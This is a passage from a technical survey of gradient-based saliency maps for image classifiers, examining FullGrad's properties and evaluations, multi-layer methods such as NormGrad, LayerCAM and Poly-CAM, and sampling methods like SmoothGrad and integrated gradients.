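Step 5 is wasteful as written because it enlarges each channel's map separately, and ResNet-50 has 26,560 channels in its 53 convolutional layers. Bilinear interpolation is linear, because its weights depend only on position, so adding maps before enlarging them gives the same result as adding them afterwards. A program can therefore add up all the channel maps that share a grid size, within and across layers, and enlarge five maps instead of 26,560. It still has to take absolute values and rescale the maps before adding, since without absolute values 2 and −2 would cancel.

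Counting the channels at each grid size also shows how fine a FullGrad map really is.

| Grid in ResNet-50 | Channels | Share of all channels |
|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 64 | 0.2% |
| 56×56 | 1,408 | 5.3% |
| 28×28 | 3,584 | 13.5% |
| 14×14 | 10,240 | 38.6% |
| 7×7 | 11,264 | 42.4% |

Each channel can add at most 1 at any location, and about 81% of the channels have a grid of 14×14 or coarser. Only the image term has a 224×224 grid. The map therefore nominally has the same resolution as the image, but much of its content is as coarse as Grad-CAM's. Grabska-Barwińska also objects that FullGrad gives too much weight to low-resolution layers because they have more channels. VGG-16's grids are somewhat finer, with 3% of its channels at full resolution and 36% at 14×14.

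Idiap, the Swiss research institute where Srinivas and Fleuret worked, published the reference code, *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019). When a user first loads a network, the code checks that the split adds up to the network's output. It also offers two variants, neither of which has the completeness property. Simple FullGrad adds up the layers' gradient maps without the biases, so it doesn't need to find the implicit biases. Smooth FullGrad keeps the biases but averages the gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, so it needs more passes.

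### Why one map cannot have both properties

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that a single map cannot be enough, and support this with a proof. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region it is a linear function $f(x) = w^T x + b$. Around $(1, 1)$, the small network above is $6x_1 - 3x_2 + 3.5$, where 3.5 is the sum of its bias-gradients.

The proof concerns two properties, weak dependence on the input and completeness. A map has weak dependence if, within a region, it depends only on $w$ and $b$ and so is the same for every image. The input gradient has this property because it equals $w$ throughout the region. The proof uses a broad definition of completeness, which requires only a fixed rule, such as adding up the attributions, for recovering the network's output from the map and the image.

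An image with $D$ values gives a map with $D$ values, but $w$ and $b$ together have $D + 1$. With weak dependence, the map compresses these $D + 1$ numbers into $D$, so two different linear functions must share a map. The rule would then have to give the same output for both functions at every image in the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which is a contradiction.

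Raising the small network's output bias from 0.5 to 10.5 changes its output from 6.5 to 16.5 but leaves the input gradient at $(6, -3)$. The image and the gradient map are the same in both cases, so no rule can compute both outputs from them alone.

Besides counting numbers, the proof must assume that the map varies continuously with $w$ and $b$. Without that assumption, a contrived function could pack $D + 1$ real numbers into $D$ without loss, for example by interleaving their decimal digits. The assumption is mild, because a map that violated it would be useless as a heatmap.

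Comparing the image with a baseline does not avoid the problem in general. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. In an example from Srinivas and Fleuret, it rates $x_1$ higher at $(4, 4)$ and $x_2$ higher at $(1.5, 1.5)$, although the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ at both points. The input gradient has both properties in a network without biases, where $b$ is always zero.

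The full set of gradients and bias-gradients also has both properties, because it contains one number for each input and one for each bias. However, the proof doesn't show that so many numbers are necessary. The input gradient and the single number $b$ would be enough, which in the example are $(6, -3)$ and 3.5. Only experiments can justify the further choice to divide $b$ among thousands of channels and display the parts by location.

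### What post-processing removes

The FullGrad map has neither weak dependence nor completeness. Its image term changes with the image inside a region, and post-processing makes it impossible to recover the class score from the map. Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate and say that different post-processing can restore one property or the other. They chose the default because it gave the sharpest maps.

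Taking absolute values removes the sign, as it does in the input-gradient map, so a bright area may be evidence for or against the class. Grad-CAM, in contrast, leaves negative evidence blank.

After rescaling, a channel whose largest bias-gradient is 0.001 and a channel whose largest is 10 both have a maximum of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted channels to have an equal influence on the map, which is reasonable if large values would otherwise hide the rest. But this means a channel with almost no effect on the class score can influence the map as much as one that determines it.

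Rescaling also cancels the biases. Within a channel, every bias-gradient is the same constant $b_k$ times the local gradient $g_{ij}$. Taking absolute values and rescaling gives

$$\frac{|b_k||g_{ij}| - \min|b_k||g|}{\max|b_k||g| - \min|b_k||g|} = \frac{|g_{ij}| - \min|g|}{\max|g| - \min|g|}$$

unless $b_k$ is exactly zero. The published formula therefore produces a sum of rescaled gradient maps in which the values of the biases play no part. If Simple FullGrad uses the same layers and the same post-processing, its layer maps should be identical. Software that takes the minimum and maximum over a whole layer instead of each channel would behave differently, because channels with larger biases would then keep larger values. Anyone comparing FullGrad results from different programs should check which version each one uses.

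FullGrad's rescaling removes class information from the map of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. For channel $k$, the gradient of the class score is $w^c_k/49$ wherever the final ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Rescaling each channel turns these values into 1 and 0, regardless of the size or sign of $w^c_k$. (If the channel is active at all 49 locations, the formula becomes 0/0 and the program needs a special rule.) The sum over channels is then the number of active channels at each location, which is the same for every class. Grad-CAM uses the same layer but multiplies each channel by $w^c_k$, so its map depends on the class. In FullGrad, the class can affect the map only through earlier layers and the image term.

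FullGrad's map omits the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. This weakens one of the paper's arguments against input gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the network $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0 x + b_0) + b_1$ and object that its input gradient stays the same under any change to $b_1$ and under small changes to $b_0$. Replacing $b_1$ with a random number would therefore leave the input-gradient map unchanged, so input gradients would fail a randomisation test.

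The exact split depends on both biases, but a classifier's FullGrad map does not depend on the bias of its final layer. Raising the final bias for "boxer" in ResNet-50 until the network labelled every photograph a boxer would not change the FullGrad map for "boxer". A third-party implementation, keras_explainable's *Full Gradients*, also excludes the output layer when it collects biases. With per-channel rescaling, small changes to the biases of convolutional layers don't affect the map either, as long as they don't switch a ReLU on or off or make a bias zero.

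Leaving out the final bias is defensible because it is the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any location. The same argument applies to input gradients.

### The original experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret first tested the map by removing pixels from ImageNet validation images, using VGG-16 with batch normalisation. They began by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels, as is usual, but for several methods this changed the output about as much as removing random pixels did. They therefore removed the lowest-scoring pixels instead and measured the fractional change in the output for the most confident class, which should be small if the map is good.

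FullGrad caused less change than Grad-CAM, input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and random removal. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the numbers. According to the poster for *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, the curves cover removals from about 0.1% to 10% of the pixels, so the test mostly measures how well a method identifies the least important tenth of an image. This may put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because its ReLU can set large areas to exactly zero, leaving the pixels that are removed first unranked. FullGrad adds up thousands of non-negative maps and rarely produces ties.

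The second test was remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, with a nine-layer VGG network. Srinivas and Fleuret removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, highest-scoring first, and averaged the results over three runs. Removing the pixels that FullGrad marked as important lowered the retrained networks' accuracy more than removing those marked by any other method in the comparison, including Grad-CAM, input gradients, integrated gradients and a squared version of SmoothGrad that had done well on this test before. This result is better evidence than the pixel-removal test because it concerns the pixels a user would look at. However, the test's blur-related bias makes the result less certain, because FullGrad's maps differ in blur from all the others.

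The default post-processing did badly when the sign mattered. In the digit-flipping task, a program tries to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels that support "8" and count against "3". Srinivas and Fleuret ran this task with a VGG-like network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both FullGrad versions in their tables leave out the rescaling, but only one takes absolute values. The table below also includes a test that removes the lowest-scoring pixels from MNIST images.

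| Method | Digit flipping: change in log-odds (higher is better) | Output change, removal fraction 0.5 (lower is better) | Output change, removal fraction 0.9 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Input gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

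Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from the worst of the gradient methods to the best at digit flipping. But it beat the plain input gradient by only about 1, with a reported spread of about 18 for both methods, so the two performed about equally well. On pixel removal, FullGrad did better without the signs, and integrated gradients did best overall. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that MNIST suits integrated gradients because its pixels are either black or white and removed pixels are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the test starts by blacking out pixels that are already black. This would explain the method's perfect score of 0.00.

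Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose the post-processing based on the measure that matters for their application. That choice makes FullGrad a family of methods, and a good result for one does not carry over to the others. The advice is also hard to follow when the user wants a faithful map but has no agreed measure of faithfulness.

### Independent tests

Grabska-Barwińska asked whether FullGrad works because of the biases or because it combines layers. The test was to remove pixels, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the network's prediction changed, and to record how much of the image had been removed. Grabska-Barwińska then repeated the test with maps that the same method had made for other images. Subtracting the second result from the first shows how much a map's fit to its own image matters, apart from any advantage of its general texture.

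In VGG-16, activation-times-gradient maps outperformed bias-gradient maps at every convolutional layer. Averaging the activation-based maps from the top three layers was enough to beat FullGrad, and averaging them across all layers did better still. Adding the image term made the result worse, even though splitting the output exactly requires it. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that FullGrad owes its success to combining layers. Retraining ResNet-50 without biases made gradient times input account for the whole output but did not improve the best maps, which also supports this view.

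Unlike the original method, Grabska-Barwińska's version of FullGrad adds up a layer's channels before taking absolute values, so large biases count for more and channels with opposite signs cancel. The original rescales each channel before adding them up, which removes the biases almost entirely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bias-gradients make poor maps, but weaker evidence about the FullGrad map that people use, which contains little information about biases.

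For ResNet-50, the best maps came from averaging activation times gradient over just the top two layers, both with a 7×7 grid, and adding more layers made the maps slightly worse. Grabska-Barwińska suspects that this is due to the stride-2 steps between stages, since they leave high-frequency artefacts in the finer layers, whereas VGG-16 shrinks its maps with max-pooling. The comparison did not include FullGrad itself, but FullGrad takes gradients from those same layers.

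FullGrad has since served as a baseline for newer methods. In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) proposed averaging over many altered versions of both the image and the activations. They report that this outperformed existing methods on every dataset, network and measure they tried, and the paper's supplementary materials list FullGrad among the methods compared. Even the version of the new method that needs less computation uses 100 combinations of altered image and altered activations, so any improvement over FullGrad would require much more computation.

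*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods on people who knew about machine learning but had no experience with attribution maps. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents. In one experiment, participants saw an animal photograph and the maps for VGG-16's four highest-scoring classes, and had to pick the map for the correct class. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 23.7% with FullGrad.

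Samuel and colleagues suggest that fine detail may have made the maps harder to use. Another possible explanation is that losing sign and size left the four FullGrad maps looking much alike. Losing the sign cannot be the whole reason, because the plain input-gradient map also uses absolute values and scored 31.7%.

FullGrad did much better when participants judged whether maps for several birds of the same species highlighted similar parts. It averaged 4.51 out of 5, the highest of the nine methods, and Grad-CAM was lowest with 3.22. In a third experiment, on whether the maps justified the network's mistakes, all nine methods scored between 3.11 and 3.38, too close to rank. FullGrad's high rating for consistency is hard to interpret given the failure to identify the class, because a method that outlined the bird in every photograph, whichever class the user asked about, would also seem very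 consistent.

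## Can maps from several layers be combined without losing the class?

When people had to pick out the FullGrad map for the correct class, they did no better than by guessing, and any method that uses early layers risks the same failure. Early layers have fine grids but respond to features that many classes share, while late layers separate the classes well but have coarse grids. Multi-layer methods are meant to combine the detail of the early layers with the class information of the late ones. They differ in how they compute each layer's map and how they merge the maps.

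### Class sensitivity by layer

A map is class-sensitive if it changes when the user asks about a different class. In ResNet-50, the backward pass for a class starts from that class's 2,048 weights in the final linear layer. Everything below that layer, including the filters and the pattern of active ReLUs, is the same for all 1,000 classes. Locations in conv2 that affect many late channels therefore tend to have large gradients for every class. The signs of these gradients may still differ between classes, but a method that takes absolute values discards them.

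In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured how much class information each layer holds by training a linear classifier on its activations. Accuracy generally rose with depth in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They also compared VGG-16's maps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation between the two maps should be close to zero, because the least probable class is normally not in the image. The correlation was close to 1 at every layer for guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that also discards negative gradients at every ReLU. Grad-CAM and activation times gradient gave negative correlations, so locations that supported one class tended to count against the other. Class sensitivity therefore depends on the method as well as the layer.

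Grad-CAM performs poorly at most layers before the last. In the pointing game on Pascal VOC photographs, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored 90.3% at the last layer, its best, but at most other layers it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of gradients, which gives a channel that responds to both dogs and cats a single weight for both.

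In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that the weights cause the problem and that even shallow layers hold class information. Their method also gives each channel one weight, but computes it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. To make the result class-sensitive, Relevance-CAM assigns negative starting values to all the other classes. A channel's weight is the average share of its units.

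Lee and colleagues compared four methods on 2,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table gives the overlap between the map and the labelled box as a share of their combined area. Score-CAM, one of the four, masks the image with each activation map and uses the resulting class probability as the channel's weight.

| Target layer | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
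|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| conv3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| conv4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| conv5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All four methods weight the same activation maps, so the differences at conv2 must come from the weights. Much of Grad-CAM's failure there is therefore due to poor weights, which Lee and colleagues attribute to gradients becoming noisy as they pass through many layers. Even with better weights, conv2 did not outperform conv5, although scoring against a box gives no credit for following an object's outline.

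The evidence for class information in shallow layers is weaker. In one example, Relevance-CAM separated a zebra from an elephant at conv2, but a channel that detects stripes could do that without any information about zebras as a class. In another, the conv2 map for "magpie" also highlighted the rod the bird was sitting on. Results also vary by network. Lee and colleagues kept the highest-scoring half of the pixels and measured how far the class probability fell. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 39% with the conv3 map and 22% with the conv5 map. On VGG-16, it was 72% at the third pooling layer and 22% at the last.

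Other methods designed for intermediate layers also lose accuracy in shallow layers. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports that one of them, PCS, had a pixel-level precision 30.97% lower at the first stage of a ResNet than at the last.

### NormGrad

Rebuffi and colleagues introduced NormGrad as a method that works at any layer. It measures how strongly each location would change the network's weights in a training step. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every location, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to them is a sum with one term per location. For a filter of size 1×1, the term at location $u$ is the matrix $g_u x_u^T$, where $x_u$ lists the activations entering the layer at $u$ and $g_u$ lists the gradients at its output. NormGrad's score for the location is the size of this matrix (the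 square root of its summed squares), which simplifies to

$$N_u = \lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert$$

Rebuffi and colleagues imagine an extra layer that passes its input on unchanged, which lets them apply the formula anywhere in the network. Maps made with and without this layer had correlations of at least 94% at all nine layers they checked.

NormGrad can give two classes the same score because it uses the size of the gradient but not its direction. Suppose two channels have activations $(3, 4)$ at some location, and the gradients are $(1, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0, -1)$ for "cat". NormGrad gives the location a score of 5 for both classes. Summing the products of activation and gradient, as HiResCAM does, gives 3 for "dog" and −4 for "cat". Rebuffi and colleagues therefore also offer selective NormGrad, which takes these products, sets negative ones to zero and measures the size of what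 remains. It gives 3 for "dog" and 0 for "cat".

They also found that taking one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map made nearly all methods more class-sensitive, as measured by a weaker correlation between the maps for the most and least probable classes. The step requires one more forward and backward pass.

### When combining layers helps

Rebuffi and colleagues combined maps from different depths and tested them with the pointing game on Pascal VOC. They tried four ways of weighting the layers and merged the maps by adding or multiplying them. The "difficult" images contain at least two classes, and the target covers less than a quarter of the picture. Each cell gives the accuracy of the best single layer, then that of the best combination.

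| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
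| Gradient | 83.9 → 83.3 | 70.3 → 69.4 | 86.6 → 82.7 | 66.4 → 67.4 |

Of the nine methods tested, only the first two in the table improved in all four columns. Both multiply each activation by its own gradient and use the sign of the product, so their shallow maps can still depend on the class. NormGrad, which does not use the sign, got slightly worse. Grad-CAM lost about six points on VGG-16, where its shallow maps added errors that even the best weighting could not suppress.

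The pointing game tests only the location of a map's peak, and Rebuffi and colleagues counted a hit if the peak fell within 15 pixels of the object. Their results are good evidence that a combined map can stay on the right object among several, but little evidence that the added detail is correct. The gains are also slightly overstated, because the table reports the best of eight combinations.

### Sum, maximum or product?

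Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a striped cat, and the user requests maps for the class "dog". A map from a deep layer, enlarged to a finer grid, has higher values on the dog than on the cat, but a noisy map from a shallow layer has its highest values on the cat's stripes.

| Location | Deep map | Shallow map | Sum | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's outline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
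| Dog's flank | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Cat's stripes | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The sum and the maximum both peak on the cat. The product peaks on the dog's outline, because a location scores highly only when both maps highlight it. A product can also lower the values of a blurry deep map where it extends past the edge of an object, whereas adding a non-negative map or taking the maximum never lowers a value.

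One drawback of multiplication is that the dog's flank now scores lower than the cat's stripes, because smooth fur barely registers in the shallow map. Another is that if the deep map is zero over an entire object, the product is zero there too, whatever the shallow map's values.

Weighting the layers reduces these problems. Raising the deep map to the power 0.75 and the shallow map to the power 0.25 before multiplying gives 0.57 for the dog's outline, 0.43 for its flank and 0.18 for the stripes. A weighted sum with the same weights gives 0.60, 0.55 and 0.33, so both parts of the dog still score higher than the stripes, but by a smaller margin.

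In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests of activation times gradient and selective NormGrad, multiplying the layers' maps beat adding them in 25 of 32 comparisons with the same layer weights. The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between multiplying and adding. When they weighted each layer of VGG-16 by how much its average activations varied between images, activation times gradient lost about seven points on the difficult images, because this variation drops in the network's last two layers. Weighting each layer by the accuracy of a linear classifier improved both methods on both networks.

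*Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* also uses multiplication, in a model trained to locate objects from image labels alone. According to the paper, conventional fusion easily buries shallow features in background noise.

### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, combine layers by taking the maximum. To produce usable maps from shallow layers, they weight each location separately instead of giving the whole channel one weight. The method works as follows:

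1. Run a forward pass and keep the activations at the end of each stage, just before the grid shrinks.
2. Run one backward pass from the class score to the earliest of these layers.
3. Set negative gradients to zero, multiply each activation by the remaining gradient at its location, and add up the channels: $$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\right)\odot A^k\right)$$
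4. Scale up the maps from the shallowest stages, because their values are otherwise too small to affect the result.
5. Enlarge all the maps to the same size and take the largest value at each pixel.

LayerCAM handles both versions of the earlier four-location example correctly. The active corner has an activation of 4, and LayerCAM scores it 4 when its gradient is 1 and 0 when its gradient is −1. Grad-CAM scored it 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

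Discarding negative gradients also discards evidence against the class. If two channels at one location contribute 3 and −5, HiResCAM adds them to get −2, while LayerCAM gives 3. This happens even at conv5 of ResNet-50, where LayerCAM keeps only the channels with positive weights for the class. A location that lowers the class score overall can therefore still appear in the map, which makes maps for different classes more alike. The fifth step also makes the result depend on the scaling in the fourth. If the scaling is too weak, the shallow maps add nothing because they never exceed the deep one, and if it is too strong, they cover the deep map with noise.

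Jiang and colleagues used LayerCAM's maps to locate and outline objects with networks trained only on image labels, and report that the maps were more effective and reliable than those of existing methods. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) later measured insertion and deletion instead of localisation, on 2,000 ImageNet images. On VGG-16, LayerCAM had the same insertion score as Grad-CAM, 0.58, and a better deletion score, 0.14 against 0.18. On ResNet-50 the two were practically equal, with 0.65 each on insertion and 0.30 against 0.31 on deletion. An improvement in deletion alone is weak evidence, because sharper maps tend to score better on that test. Englebert and colleagues also found LayerCAM's maps noisier than those of ordinary CAM methods. Eshghi and colleagues warn more generally that higher resolution can amplify noise if a map is only weakly tied to the class.

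### SMOE Scale

The SMOE Scale method, which Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) introduced in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, takes its fine detail from the forward pass alone. It reads the activations at the end of each of ResNet-50's five grid sizes, from 112×112 to 7×7. At each location it computes one number from the activations $x_1, \dots, x_r$ of all $r$ channels, whose mean is $\mu$:

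$$\varphi = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\mu\log_2\frac{\mu}{x_k}$$

The score is high where activations are large and vary a lot between channels. If all channels have the same activation, the score is 0. If half are at 2 and half at 3, it is 0.074, and if half are at 2 and half at 4, it is 0.255. Adding a tiny constant to each activation avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The measure is based on the idea that an informative location should strongly activate a few channels and barely activate the rest.

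The program rescales each of the five maps to between 0 and 1, enlarges them and takes a weighted average. This adds at most about 1% to the computation of a forward pass, but the formula contains no class score, so the combined map is the same for every class. To make it specific to a class, Mundhenk and colleagues multiply it by a Grad-CAM++ map at each pixel. Multiplying it instead by one minus the Grad-CAM++ map shows what activated the network without supporting the class.

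They evaluated the maps by retraining ResNet-50 on altered ImageNet pictures. A good map should give high keep-and-retrain accuracy and low remove-and-retrain accuracy, so they added up the accuracies for each test and subtracted the remove-and-retrain total from the keep-and-retrain total. Some differences in the table are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Map | Keep-and-retrain total | Remove-and-retrain total | Difference |
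|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| SMOE Scale, equal layer weights | 3.62 | 2.46 | 1.15 |
| SMOE Scale, weights from a layer-by-layer test | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Gradient with squared SmoothGrad | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| SMOE Scale times Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

The combined map scored highest, but its 1.44 was a small improvement on the 1.37 that Grad-CAM++ achieved alone with a 7×7 grid. ResNet-50 is about 77% accurate on unaltered images, so a total of 3.66 must include at least five accuracies, and the improvement averages less than one percentage point per accuracy. Better layer weights also raised the SMOE Scale score from 1.15 to 1.30. These weights range from 0.18 at the finest grid to 0.72 at the coarsest. Weighting the layers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gave 1.28.

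The plain gradient scored only 0.04 because removing its highest-scoring pixels hurt accuracy only slightly more than keeping them did. The same gradient scored 1.41 after squaring and averaging over 15 noisy copies of each image, so the low score does not apply to gradient methods in general. Mundhenk and colleagues took the scores for the averaged gradient methods from Hooker and colleagues' earlier benchmark, and small differences in training between the two studies could explain a gap as small as 0.03.

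### Poly-CAM

Poly-CAM also multiplies maps, but it limits what the shallow ones can change. Englebert and colleagues start with a CAM map at the last convolutional layer and work back through earlier stages. At each step, they double the current map's grid size, divide each value of the next earlier stage's class-weighted activation map by the average of its local block, and multiply the two maps.

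Suppose the coarse map has a value of 8 at one location, and the four finer locations beneath it have values of 1, 3, 0 and 0. Dividing each finer value by their average, 1, and multiplying by 8 gives 8, 24, 0 and 0, which still average 8. In practice the method interpolates the averages, so the match is approximate. The shallow layer determines how the score is divided within a block but has little influence on the block's total. Bright stripes on a cat therefore cannot take score from a dog unless both fall within the same coarse block, where any strong edge can take most of the score.

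An ablation supports this design. Maps from single early layers lost nearly all class specificity and highlighted elements all over the image, even with Poly-CAM's own class weights. The combined maps improved as Englebert and colleagues added more layers.

The table below gives insertion minus deletion on the same 2,000 images. Zoom-CAM is another method that combines gradients and activations from many layers.

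| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM, best version | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Poly-CAM's lead over the gradient methods is small and disappears on VGG-16. Poly-CAM also requires far more computation because, instead of using gradients, it finds each channel's weight by masking the image with the channel's activation map and recording how the class probability changes. The five layers used in ResNet-50 have 3,904 channels, and the best version tests each channel twice, once showing the region the map highlights and once hiding it.

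In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu et al. also filter out pixels that do not contribute to the class. They report that map resolution has almost no effect on their method's performance, and that it clearly outperforms existing CAM methods at shallow and intermediate layers.

### Choosing layer weights for each image

Most of these methods use the same layer weights for every image. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes new weights for each image. It makes a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer and scores each layer by the average (or, optionally, the largest) of its channel weights. It leaves out layers that score zero or less and caps the remaining scores at a percentile $p$ that the user chooses, a technique called winsorisation. It then rescales the scores to between 0.1 and 1 and uses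 them as weights in a sum of the maps.

For example, suppose four layers have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5. Without a cap, their weights are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 1, so the fourth layer dominates. A cap of 0.3 lowers the fourth weight to 0.14 and makes the sum close to a plain average. Lowering $p$ therefore gives early layers more influence relative to late ones.

A layer's score is a doubtful measure of its importance to the class, because it depends on grid size. Grad-CAM's channel weight is a gradient averaged over locations. If raising a whole channel by a fixed amount has the same effect on the class score at conv2 as at conv5, the weight at conv2 is 1/64 as large, because the effect is spread over 3,136 locations instead of 49. The cap limits this imbalance but doesn't correct it. The early-layer maps also have the weaknesses that Rebuffi and colleagues found, because they come from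 Grad-CAM.

Wall and colleagues nevertheless report better results than Grad-CAM on Pascal VOC. With DenseNet-121, overlap with the object rose from 39.0% to 46.8%, insertion rose from 0.623 to 0.656, and deletion, where lower is better, fell from 0.242 to 0.197. To get these figures, they tried 11 values of $p$ on each image and kept the best result for each measure separately. They describe this as simulating an expert who adjusts the setting, but the overlap score chooses $p$ using the labelled outline, which a real user would not have. Choosing the best of 11 maps would also raise the score of almost any adjustable method. With one value of $p$ for all images, even the worst setting beat FullGrad on every measure. This comparison is fairer, but FullGrad is a weak baseline.

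Each test image also contained only one labelled class. A map that outlined the main object regardless of class would score well on these images, so the higher overlap cannot show whether Winsor-CAM's map stays specific to the class when the early layers are added.

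## What do repeated passes through the network buy?

Most multi-layer methods get their detail from a single forward and backward pass. Other methods run the network on many altered copies of the image and average the results. The benefit of the extra passes depends on how the copies differ. Adding noise reduces speckle, fading the image towards a blank one makes the attributions add up to a known total, and enlarging the image gives the last layer a finer grid.

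### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to every pixel, computes the input-gradient map $M_c$, repeats this $n$ times and takes the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the recommended noise level as 10–20%, meaning $\sigma$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times the range of pixel values in the image. With 50 copies, the method needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes. If the errors in the copies were independent, averaging 50 of them would shrink the typical error to about a seventh of a single copy's, and halving that would take 200 copies.

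Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input removes only what varies between copies. The noise often changes which position in a max-pooling window holds the maximum, so the averaged gradient spreads over the window. Stride-2 convolutions leave a grid pattern in the gradient that stays in the same place, so extra copies should do little to remove it.

With enough copies, the average gradient equals the gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy versions of the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes SmoothGrad's maps as much clearer than the plain gradient but slightly less local. If the noise is strong enough to confuse the classifier, the map partly describes how the classifier handles images unlike the original.

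Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A pure white pixel exceeds it in half of the copies, whereas a mid-grey pixel leaves it in only about 1% of copies at 20% noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid samples add extra noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.62%, and changes the sampling to reduce this noise.

The benefit can still be large, as it was in Mundhenk and colleagues' retraining comparison, although squaring the gradient contributed there too.

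Smilkov and colleagues also applied the averaging to other gradient methods and judged the resulting maps more coherent from example pictures. The pass counts multiply, so averaging over 50 noisy copies of an image with a method that needs 200 passes takes 10,000 passes. Adding noise while training the network also made the maps cleaner, and combining it with averaging worked best. Training with noise adds no passes per image, but it changes the network that the map describes.

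### Integrated gradients

Sensitivity near one image is a poor guide to a feature's total effect when the class score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the image $x$, then multiplying by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

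"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black baseline for object recognition, so the points on the line from the baseline to the photograph are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the network. A baseline of zeros is then a uniform grey, and the copies differ in contrast.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness in the form

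$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The saturating function from the FullGrad paper, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows how this works. On the path from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the input difference of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

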